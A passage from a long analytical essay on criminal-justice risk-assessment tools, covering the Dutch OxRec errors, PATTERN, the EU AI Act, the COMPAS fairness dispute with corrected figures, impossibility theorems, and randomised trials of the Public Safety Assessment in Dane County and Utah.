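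In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate says that the errors led to a wrong assessment of risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". Neither the figure nor the word "recommendations" matches the report. The figure may be the share of combinations with at least one wrong category, which must lie between 21% and 27%. The inspectorate simulated scores and did not examine officers' recommendations. A member of parliament repeated the claim the next day as a quarter of "cases".

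### The effects on advice and sentences

The inspectorate did not study whether the errors changed any officer's advice or any judge's ruling, but it found evidence that officers took the scores seriously. Their final assessment matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, although agreement alone proves little. Some of the five officers it interviewed said the score could settle a doubtful case. The inspectorate also found references to OxRec in 97 published court rulings.

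A training podcast told officers that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also said that if the tool rated someone low risk and they thought medium, they could check whether the score was only a point or two from the next category and adjust their judgment accordingly. That is bad advice because the tool's forecasts of any reoffending were wrong by about five points on average.

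The probation service replied that OxRec doesn't decide anything and officers use it as a "mirror" to check a judgment they have already formed. The government repeats this in its letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). While the tool is paused, officers use a structured questionnaire and have colleagues check their work. The service accepted all the inspectorate's recommendations, including a full check of the software, and intends to bring OxRec back afterwards.

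The ministry regretted the errors but said nobody could establish afterwards whether they had changed officers' advice, because human judgment can't be reconstructed. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked whether the government knew of anyone who had demonstrably received an unjustly harsher punishment because of the scores. The minister answered "no" and referred to the same letter. That is weak reassurance, because the reason given in the letter also means the government couldn't have found such a person.

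The ministry is right that it can't rerun an officer's judgment. But if the service kept the answers officers entered, it could recalculate every score since 2018 and count the people whose category changes. It could then review the advice for those still in prison or under supervision, starting with people whose score had been too high. It could also compare the advice officers gave on similar people before and after the repair in autumn 2025. If the advice changed along with the scores, the tool was doing more than reflecting officers' own judgment.

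Pausing OxRec took a long time. Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, told parliament that the inspectorate had informed the service and the ministry of its preliminary findings in mid-2025, and that officers needed new working arrangements before they could safely stop using the tool. At the usual rate, they would have used it about 25,000 more times between July and February. Preparing thousands of officers for a change takes time, but the service could have printed a warning on each report in the meantime. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

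### PATTERN in US federal prisons

The United States had a similar problem with PATTERN, which the federal prison service uses to forecast reoffending. Prisoners can earn credits by taking part in programmes such as job training and drug treatment, but generally only those PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk can use the credits to leave prison early.

The Justice Department introduced PATTERN in 2019. Its developers used records of about 220,000 people released between 2009 and 2015, and its AUC was about 0.8, higher than OxRec's in either country. The First Step Act, the 2018 statute that created the system, requires the department to validate the tool every year and publish the results.

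The review published in December 2021 found errors in how PATTERN scored prisoners. The next month, the broadcaster NPR reported that about 14,000 people, close to a tenth of the federal prison population, had ended up in the wrong risk category. The department corrected the errors and adopted a new version in 2022.

The revalidation also found that PATTERN still ranked prisoners well, with AUCs in the high 0.70s. A tool can have a good AUC and still put thousands of people in the wrong risk category, because changing their scores by a point or two barely affects the overall ranking. But if one point moves a prisoner from low to medium risk, he may lose his chance of early release. A validation study should also report how many people change category when researchers correct the scores.

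It took about two years to find the errors in PATTERN and seven to find those in OxRec. The statute probably explains much of the difference, because it required someone to check for errors by a deadline. The Dutch service had no such deadline, and neither did Canada's prison service in the Ewert case.

### Rearrest is not crime

Even a perfect validation study can test a tool only against recorded outcomes. For "general" reoffending, PATTERN forecasts whether a person will be arrested or returned to federal custody within three years. Like the Public Safety Assessment's arrest score, this forecast doesn't give the chance that the person will commit a crime.

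Police sometimes arrest innocent people and fail to find many of the guilty. People can also return to custody for breaking supervision rules, such as by missing an appointment. In February 2026 the Dutch justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026) noted that reoffending figures from police data include people whom a court later acquitted. It postponed deciding whether to use such data in future research.

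Suppose 40% of released prisoners in each of two towns commit another crime. Police in the first town arrest half of those who do, and police in the second arrest a quarter. Ignoring wrongful arrests, 20% of the first group and 10% of the second are rearrested. A tool that predicts a 20% risk for everyone in the first group and 10% for everyone in the second is perfectly calibrated for rearrest, but it makes the first group look twice as dangerous even though both groups are equally likely to commit another crime.

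External validation can't detect this error, because the test data contain it too. Retraining on local arrests would reproduce it, and software verification would miss it, because verification checks only whether the program correctly calculates what it was designed to calculate.

Convictions exclude most people who were wrongly arrested, but they miss even more crimes than arrests do and depend on what prosecutors choose to charge. They also take longer, so a two-year study may end before the courts decide the cases. Arrests for serious violence are probably a better measure of who commits crimes than arrests for drug possession, because victims report many violent crimes, whereas police mostly find possession by searching people.

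A developer can at least test the tool against both arrests and convictions. If its forecasts rank people in much the same order for both outcomes, the choice between them matters less. But if one neighbourhood looks dangerous only when the outcome is arrest, the court should ask why before it detains people from there. The score should also have an accurate name, such as "chance of another arrest within two years" rather than "risk of reoffending", which goes beyond what the data can support.

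### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some crime predictions and classifies AI systems that help law enforcement assess a person's risk of offending as "high-risk". Several of its requirements for high-risk systems address the failures in OxRec.

A system's training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the place where people will use the system. Data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009 would be hard to defend for a system used on Dutch suspects in 2025. The system must also be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state its accuracy. It must keep automatic logs, which could help investigators recalculate old scores if the logs record enough detail. The people who oversee the system must understand its limits and be able to disregard its output, and a podcast that compares their judgment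 to a coin toss would be poor training for that.

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no minimum AUC or maximum calibration error, leaving those limits mostly to technical standards and regulators. A service could formally meet the duty by declaring an AUC of 0.68 and explaining why it considers that good enough.

These duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The inspectorate thinks most of the duties won't apply to OxRec until August 2, 2030, because public authorities get extra time for systems already in use.

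Under the Act's transitional rules, an existing system can lose that extra time if someone significantly changes its design after the duties begin. Retraining OxRec on Dutch data in 2028 might count as such a change. An agency could therefore postpone the duties by leaving an outdated model alone, even though the Netherlands needed its model updated.

### Whether a regression formula is AI

All this depends on OxRec being AI. The probation service thinks it isn't, because it doesn't keep learning while officers use it. The inspectorate replies that the Act says only that an AI system "may" adapt after release. The inspectorate seems right, and most machine-learning systems in use don't adapt by themselves either.

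It is harder to say whether OxRec "infers" its output from its input, as the Act's definition requires. The inspectorate thinks it does, because an algorithm learned the weights from 37,100 cases with known outcomes. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find this reading plausible but not certain. In a Cox regression, researchers choose the variables and how they combine, and the algorithm only estimates the weights. A neural network can also find combinations that nobody specified. For example, it might find that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group.

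That distinction doesn't separate statistics from machine learning very well. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists usually call it machine learning. Whether a method is called statistics or machine learning depends partly on who uses it and for what purpose. OxRec is meant to forecast what individuals will do, which favours treating it as AI, because the Act lists predictions among the typical outputs of an AI system.

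The European Commission's guidelines exempt simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt that OxRec qualifies, since no such rule of thumb could reproduce its forecasts. But the guidelines aren't binding, so a court could adopt a narrower definition.

They also doubt the inspectorate's view that STATIC-99R and its two companions are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. Those tools came from statistical research too. The Act does not cover a tool that an officer fills in on paper, because its definition of AI requires a machine. The same ten questions could therefore fall under different rules on paper and on a screen.

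A broad definition of AI could extend the Act to ordinary statistics, including simple formulas used in schools and banks. A narrow definition would exclude some tools that can lead to people losing their freedom, even though the Act lists risk assessment in criminal justice as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

The answer hardly matters to a person waiting to be sentenced, because the swapped formulas would have done the same harm in a neural network, a spreadsheet or a paper form.

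### California's rule for pretrial tools

A 2019 California law, SB 36, covers any tool that pretrial agencies use to assess the risks of releasing a defendant, whether it is a neural network or a list of nine questions. Each agency had to validate its tool by July 2021 and must do so again at least every three years, using the most recent local data or, if it has none, data from a similar part of California. The agency must measure how well the tool forecasts missed hearings and new offences, and check for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. It must also publish the tool's questions, its weights and its validation studies.

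A Dutch version of this law would have required at least two validations of OxRec between its adoption in 2018 and its pause in 2026. It would also have made the service use recent Dutch data instead of a study of people from 2011 and 2012.

But California sets no minimum score for a tool. An agency could publish a study with an AUC of 0.55 and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't expressly require anyone to check the software. If researchers calculated scores from old case files using the published formula, they could get good results even if the court's computer was running a different formula. They need to test the scores that defendants actually received. To find an error like the Dutch one, they would also have to examine prisoners and non-prisoners separately, since the two groups' errors could cancel out.

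## Unequal error rates and the COMPAS dispute

California requires agencies to check their tools for bias, but a tool can pass one reasonable test for bias and fail another. That happened with COMPAS, the commercial tool whose scores Eric Loomis challenged in Wisconsin.

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS in the 1990s. Defendants answer a questionnaire after arrest. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes a version with 137 items, including one on how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software does not use race as an input, and it labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

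### Broward County

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where judges used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. A person counted as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing didn't count. The main comparison covered 7,214 people, and ProPublica counted both "medium" and "high" scores as predictions that a person would reoffend.

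Among defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of those who were Black and 23% of those who were white. Among defendants who did have one, it had given a low score to 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. (It compared scores with later arrests, and did not measure whether judges detained more people because of the scores.)

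Northpointe replied that flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to be arrested again. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. Other researchers found that each score corresponded to about the same rate of new arrests in both groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says both sides were right because they were measuring different things.

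The argument about race drew attention away from a clearer fault in how COMPAS rated women. Of the women it rated "high", 47.5% had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who read the label the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### A mistake in the data

*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had counted too many reoffenders. ProPublica's criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 had been observed for a full two years. ProPublica dropped those people if they had no new arrest but kept the 998 who did. Without them, the share of defendants with a new arrest falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Northpointe used the same data in its reply and also missed the mistake.

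| | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still held after the correction, because the false positive rate depends only on people with no new arrest, and the correction removed none of them. But the flag was much weaker evidence than either side had thought, since nearly half of the flagged defendants had no new arrest.

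The correction also makes COMPAS's accuracy look poor. At ProPublica's threshold, its predictions were correct for 65.8% of the corrected sample, while predicting "no new arrest" for everyone would have been correct for 63.8%. For white defendants alone, COMPAS was correct 68.9% of the time, and the simple rule would have been correct 69.8% of the time.

Northpointe's defence also got slightly weaker, because the difference between the groups' predictive values grew from about four percentage points to six. The difference disadvantaged white defendants, whose flags were wrong a little more often. Given the number of people flagged, chance could fairly easily produce a four-point difference but would rarely produce a six-point one. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) argues that researchers should test every such difference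 this way before they call it bias.

### Three meanings of equal treatment

The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out precisely.

Calibration within groups means people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. A stricter version also requires the stated probability to be correct for each group. Equal predictive value means that, at a given threshold, the same share of flagged people in each group go on to have the outcome. Groups have equal error rates when they have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

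A calibrated tool can still have unequal predictive values across groups, because "flagged" covers a range of scores. If one group's flagged members tend to score 9 or 10 and the other's tend to score 5 or 6, a larger share of the first group's flagged members will be arrested again.

A judge who sees that a defendant has been flagged needs to know the flag's predictive value, which is how likely a flagged person is to reoffend. Defendants who would not reoffend have more reason to care about the false positive rate, the chance that the tool flags people like them anyway. Both concerns are reasonable, but the two measures usually can't both be equal across groups.

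Suppose a group has *N* people and a base rate of *p*. Then *Np* of them will have a new arrest. The tool flags a share of these equal to its sensitivity, or true positive rate (TPR), so there are *Np* × TPR true positives. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Dividing the number of false positives by the *N*(1 − *p*) people with no new arrest gives Chouldechova's identity for the false positive rate (FPR):

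FPR = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here is a hypothetical tool with a PPV and TPR of 60% in both groups.

| Per 1,000 people | 50% base rate | 30% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, new arrest | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 200 | 120 |
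| Not flagged, no new arrest | 300 | 580 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The county could equalise the error rates by flagging another 160 people in the second group who will have no new arrest. The false positive rate would then be 40% in both groups. But 60% of flagged people in the first group would have a new arrest, compared with only 39% in the second, so a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret the flag.

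The identity explains much, but not all, of what ProPublica found. In the corrected data, COMPAS had an overall PPV of 52% and a TPR of 63%. A tool with those values for both races would have false positive rates of about 43% for Black defendants and 25% for white ones, close to the real 45% and 23%. But it would have a false negative rate of 37% for both races, whereas COMPAS missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 49% of white ones. Unequal base rates make some imbalance unavoidable, but they don't require the particular imbalance COMPAS had.

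Better forecasts also make the conflict less severe. If PPV and TPR were both 90% instead of 60%, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 4%.

### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity covers yes-or-no flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for probabilities. It shows that a tool can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are that the probabilities are calibrated within each group, that people who go on to have the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that the same is true of people who don't.

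The reason takes only a few lines. Let *y* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *x* the average score of those who don't, with both the same in each group. If a group's scores are calibrated, their overall average must equal its base rate, so

*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which means *x* = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × (1 − *y*).

If the groups have different values of *p*, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy this equation for both groups only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. That requires perfect prediction, with a score of 100% for everyone who has the outcome and 0% for everyone else.

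Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can't even come close to meeting all three conditions unless it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

The theorem also applies to human judges. If a judge's private estimates were calibrated for both races and the base rates differed, the judge would give higher average estimates to harmless members of one group, or lower ones to dangerous members of the other. Removing the software would therefore leave the conflict in place and make it much harder to see.

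### Untrained people and a two-variable formula

To test whether COMPAS was worth using, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College paid people online to read short descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants and predict which would reoffend within two years. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the participants' pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions did as well as COMPAS. The participants' errors also differed by race in much the same way as the software's.

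equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* complained that the researchers had wrongly described all 137 items as inputs to the risk score, when most measure a person's needs and play no part in it. That is a fair correction, but it hardly helps the company. A score that uses only a few facts is easier to replace with a public formula.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had been unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained only a few facts, nearly all of them relevant. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. About half the defendants had reoffended, so people didn't have to adjust for a low base rate. (ProPublica's mistake probably contributed to that even split.)

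Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of cases. Under the original conditions they got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They also tested predictions of new arrests for violence, which were recorded for only 11% of defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time on these, and people who got feedback were right 83% of the time. People without feedback were right only 60% of the time because they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them the base rate.

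Predicting "no violence" for everyone would also have been right 89% of the time, so a ranking test gives better evidence. Lin and colleagues used records from another tool, the LSI-R, in a state where 9% of people returned to prison. They gave participants ten extra facts about each person, such as employment and drinking, and no feedback. The half of the cases that participants thought riskiest contained 58% of those who returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The LSI-R's riskiest half contained 74%, and a new statistical model's contained 80%. The extra facts improved the model's ranking but did little to improve the participants' ranking.

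Dressel and Farid's result therefore holds for short, relevant descriptions with immediate feedback, which courts don't provide. Slobogin (2026) concludes in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* that judges would probably do much worse alone than with a valid tool, because they work with long, messy files and rarely learn what happened to the people they released. That is plausible, but the participants in both experiments were members of the public, so neither experiment measured what judges do when they see a score.

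Nor did Lin and colleagues rescue COMPAS in particular, since a formula with two variables can still match it.

### Unequal policing

All of these base rates count arrests. In Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Dressel said that Black people are more likely to have prior crimes on their records, which most likely caused the unequal errors. If police are also more likely to catch Black people for the same conduct, then both the score's inputs and the outcome used to test it exaggerate the difference between the groups.

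In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that the accuracy lost by equalising error rates is accuracy in predicting arrests, which are a biased measure of crime. They are responding to critics of fairness rules, who say this loss makes the public somewhat less safe. They also used causal methods on the Broward data and found that standard models made the racial bias in the data worse. They know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and say that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested.

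The corrected base rates in Broward County are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. If both groups were equally likely to reoffend and the gap came only from unequal policing, Black reoffenders must have been about 1.4 times as likely to be arrested as white reoffenders. That seems easy to believe for drug possession, where arrests depend mostly on whom police search, but harder to believe for robbery. The effect of unequal policing probably differs by offence, and a single score for "any new arrest" combines all offences.

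Suppose the argument is entirely right, and 60% of each group reoffended. Police would then have caught about 72% of the Black reoffenders and 50% of the white ones. Of every 100 Black defendants, 57 would have no new arrest, including 17 who had reoffended without being caught. Of every 100 white defendants, 70 would have no new arrest, including 30 uncaught reoffenders. ProPublica's false positives would therefore include people whom COMPAS had been right to flag, and these people would probably make up a larger share of the white false positives than of the Black ones. The true gap in false positive rates could easily be wider than the one ProPublica reported.

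Under those assumptions the true base rates would be equal, so the impossibility theorem would no longer apply, and a tool could in principle be fair by all three definitions at once. But nobody could check whether it was, because the only outcome on record is arrest. Equalizing the error rates for arrest wouldn't necessarily equalize the error rates for crime.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have a good argument against treating the accuracy of arrest forecasts as a measure of public safety. Their argument for any particular correction is weaker, because they also lack good data on who commits crimes, and without it nobody can show that a fairness rule improves forecasts of crime.

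Predicting an outcome that depends less on police discretion, such as arrest for serious violence, would help more than adjusting a score that predicts any arrest.

### What a court should require

A court or legislature could insist on one measure of fairness. That would at least stop a vendor from choosing the measure on which its tool looks best.

Equal error rates would be a bad choice for the one measure. A vendor could comply in Broward County by flagging about 320 more white defendants who had no new arrest, which would raise the false positive rate for white defendants to 45% without helping any Black defendants. A county could instead set a lower threshold for white defendants than for Black defendants, but it would then be treating people with the same risk differently because of their race. US courts would almost certainly apply their strictest constitutional test to such a rule,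 and few would uphold it.

Calibration within groups is a better minimum. If a score of 6 means a 40% chance of reoffending for one group and 55% for another, the judge is getting wrong information about at least one of them. Broward County's use of the general version of COMPAS for women would have failed this test. But the proponent also has to show that the tool has skill, since a tool can be calibrated without distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

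Another possibility is to require the proponent to report the counts of true and false positives and negatives for each group, and a table of outcomes by score. The report should include margins of error. If only 50 people are flagged and half are arrested again, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

But disclosure alone gives a judge no guidance on what to do. A judge who learns at a bail hearing that the false positive rates are 45% and 23% can't change the tool, and may quietly discount some defendants' scores but not others'. Two judges in the same building could easily do this differently.

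Slobogin thinks policymakers should decide how much risk justifies taking away someone's liberty, and an independent body should validate and regularly audit the tools. A clear advantage of having a legislature set the threshold is that it answers to voters and its choice applies to everyone. It also has to consider the consequences before anyone goes to jail. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as flags, Black and white defendants both had fewer false positives, but Black defendants with no new arrest were about three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, up from twice as likely under the lower threshold. Legislators who looked only at that ratio would prefer the lower threshold, although it wrongly flags more people of both races.

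Chouldechova shows how to express unequal false positive rates as a difference in penalties, which legislators can debate. If every flagged person gets the same extra time, the average penalty for people who would not be arrested again differs between two groups by that extra time multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a flag that adds 12 months, Black defendants who would not be arrested again would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who also would not be.

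Before it votes, a legislature should see that figure for several thresholds, along with the number of new arrests each would prevent. It should then set one threshold for everyone, require calibration within the groups it has named, and have all the counts published each year. These steps don't make the error rates equal, but legislators who find the remaining gap unacceptable can still reduce the harm by changing what a flag leads to, such as by replacing 12 extra months in prison with closer supervision.

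## Whether the forecast improves the decision

Replacing prison time with closer supervision helps only if supervision changes what people do, and a risk score doesn't predict that. Suppose a county can supervise 100 defendants before trial and has to choose between two groups of 100. In the first group, 40 people would miss a hearing without supervision and 38 with it. In the second, 25 would miss a hearing without supervision and 10 with it. A perfectly calibrated tool rates the first group as riskier, so a county that follows it will prevent 2 missed hearings instead of 15.

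*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defendants by what they would do under each decision a judge could make. Some would avoid another arrest whether or not the judge imposed cash bail, and some would be arrested again either way. Bail would prevent new arrests in a third group and lead to them in a fourth, perhaps because people who can't pay lose their jobs while in jail. An ordinary risk score forecasts only what people will do if the judge releases them without bail, so people from different groups can have the same score.

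Sometimes a forecast is all a decision needs. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues give the example of an umbrella. We know it keeps people dry, so we only need to predict whether it will rain. Jail is similar in one respect, since a person in jail can't skip a hearing. The effects of cash bail and supervision are much less certain.

### The comparison with judges

Supporters of risk tools think the tools should be compared with officials who decide without them, not with perfection. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the existing criminal justice system as inconsistent, often mistaken in its predictions and unequal in its effects. On this view, a tool that is wrong about 30% of defendants would be worth using if judges were wrong about 40%.

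It is fair to compare a forecasting tool with unaided judges, because a court that abandons a flawed tool still relies on the judge's own forecasts. But that comparison requires measuring the judges too, and the unaided judge isn't the only alternative. If a county could prevent just as many missed hearings by texting people reminders, it wouldn't need to score anyone's risk of missing one.

The best-known evidence for the tools comes from New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, give the published results. With the same number of people in jail, the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have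 jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. ("Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court.)

The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and jail low-risk people who faced serious ones. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest defendants. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of the problem was inconsistency.

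### The selective-labels problem

These simulations have a basic problem, known as selective labels. Courts learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant, so the data lack this outcome for everyone kept in jail.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A strict judge jails 40 who seem agitated in court, and 12 of the 60 she releases (20%) miss a hearing. A model trained on her cases would give all 100 a 20% chance of missing one. But if agitation does predict missed hearings, and 20 of the 40 she jailed would have missed one, the true rate is 32%. A simulation that used the model's forecasts to release everyone would predict 20 missed hearings when there would be 32. It would make the model look best in the cases where the judge had information the model lacked.

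Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones, which they could do because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge gets 100 defendants and releases 60, of whom 12 miss a hearing. A lenient judge gets 100 similar defendants and releases 90, of whom 25 miss a hearing. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released and 30 more, those 30 account for 13 of the missed hearings, a rate of 43%. Even the lenient judge jails ten people. If he had released them too, anywhere from 25 to 35 defendants could have missed a hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about people like these ten and still found large potential gains.

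Judges may also care about things other than missed hearings and arrests. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting a model decide the kinds of case in which judges made these mistakes was an improvement, but letting it decide every case was better only under some assumptions about how bad each type of error is.

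### Kentucky and Virginia

When courts adopted risk tools, judges kept the final decision. Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. According to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. By early 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits. Even at first, the share of people held in jail fell only slightly, presumably because many of those spared bail could have paid it.

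Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, hoping to send fewer low-risk people to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores, but it detected no fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. An earlier version found that sentences got longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

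Virginia's judges also departed from the tool's recommendations in consistent ways. They were more lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tends to rate as high risk. A judge can agree that a 19-year-old will probably reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment than a man of 40, but a simulation that scores judges only on reoffending would count this leniency as an error. Judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which is much harder to defend.

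In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, if judges had strictly followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison and reoffending would have been slightly higher. The judges didn't make this tradeoff, although it was roughly what the legislature wanted.

### The trials in Dane County and Utah

Neither state ran an experiment, so other changes could explain some of these results. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in an experiment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, officials at bail hearings saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. Defendants didn't know which half they were in.

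Randomisation also avoids much of the selective-labels problem. Suppose each half contains 600 people who would cause no trouble if released. Judges release 430 of them without seeing the scores and 450 with the scores, so showing judges the scores spares 20 harmless people from bail. The difference would still be 20 if each half contained 700 harmless people, so nobody needs to know the true number.

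*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Judges' choices between bail and release matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases when they didn't see it and about 75% when they did. Seeing it didn't make their decisions significantly more accurate.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. The scores changed some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, officials released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But across all defendants, 28% had a new arrest when officials saw the scores, compared with 27% when they didn't. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities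 didn't change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect", which is a little too strong. The full trial, with about 4,700 cases, had an 80% chance of detecting a change in new arrests of about 3.6 percentage points, but it could easily have missed a change of two points. Still, the results make gains like those simulated in New York look very unlikely in Dane County.

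A second trial, in four Utah counties, changed decisions in a different way. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases in which judges set bail from paper files, without a hearing.

| | Dane County | Utah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 66% |
| Judges chose it without seeing the PSA | 75% | 18% |
| Judges chose it after seeing the PSA | 74% | 24% |

(The first row covers the cases in which judges didn't see the PSA.)

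The PSA's recommendations were about equally lenient in Dane County and Utah, but Utah's judges were stricter. In Dane County, the recommendations were harsher than the judges' own decisions, and using the PSA mostly changed which defendants got cash bail rather than how many. In Utah, using it made judges more lenient, although they still required bail in 72% of the cases where it recommended release.

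Whether Utah's decisions got better depends on how much harm bail does compared with a new arrest. Imai and colleagues tried many possible values. The more harm they attributed to bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better than those made without it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the Dane County data to test the language model Llama 3 on the same facts the PSA uses. It would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judges did. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it had only a short list of facts and one prompt, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. No published trial seems to have given real judges a language model's forecasts and measured what happened to defendants.

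### Why the simulated gains shrank

The New York simulation replaced judges with an algorithm, while the PSA only advised them. In Dane County, showing judges the PSA's recommendation raised their agreement with it by less than six percentage points, which is too small a change to produce the benefits of automatic decisions.

The tools also differed. The New York model learned from local cases and could find complicated patterns, while the PSA adds up nine factors with the same weights everywhere. Griffin and colleagues found that defendants in Dane County with high scores for failure to appear missed hearings only somewhat more often than those with low scores.

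Perhaps the most important difference is in what the judges were deciding, because even perfect forecasts can't do much good if the decision hardly affects what people do. The simulation assumed that the model's forecasts could send people to jail, where they can't miss a hearing. Dane County's officials mostly chose whether to require cash bail, which Griffin and colleagues estimate affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If the scores changed about 6% of decisions, and these changes fell on defendants at random, about three defendants in 1,000 would have behaved differently.

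Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. They cite a 2019 review of 22 studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending but rated more than half the studies at serious risk of bias. Results also vary by place. After each adopted a tool, detention before trial fell dramatically in New Jersey but rose in Lucas County, Ohio, according to an opinion article in The Hill. New Jersey nearly abolished cash bail at the same time, so the tool may explain little of the drop.

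### Officials who override and officials who defer

Having a human make the final decision protects people only if that human can tell when the tool is wrong.

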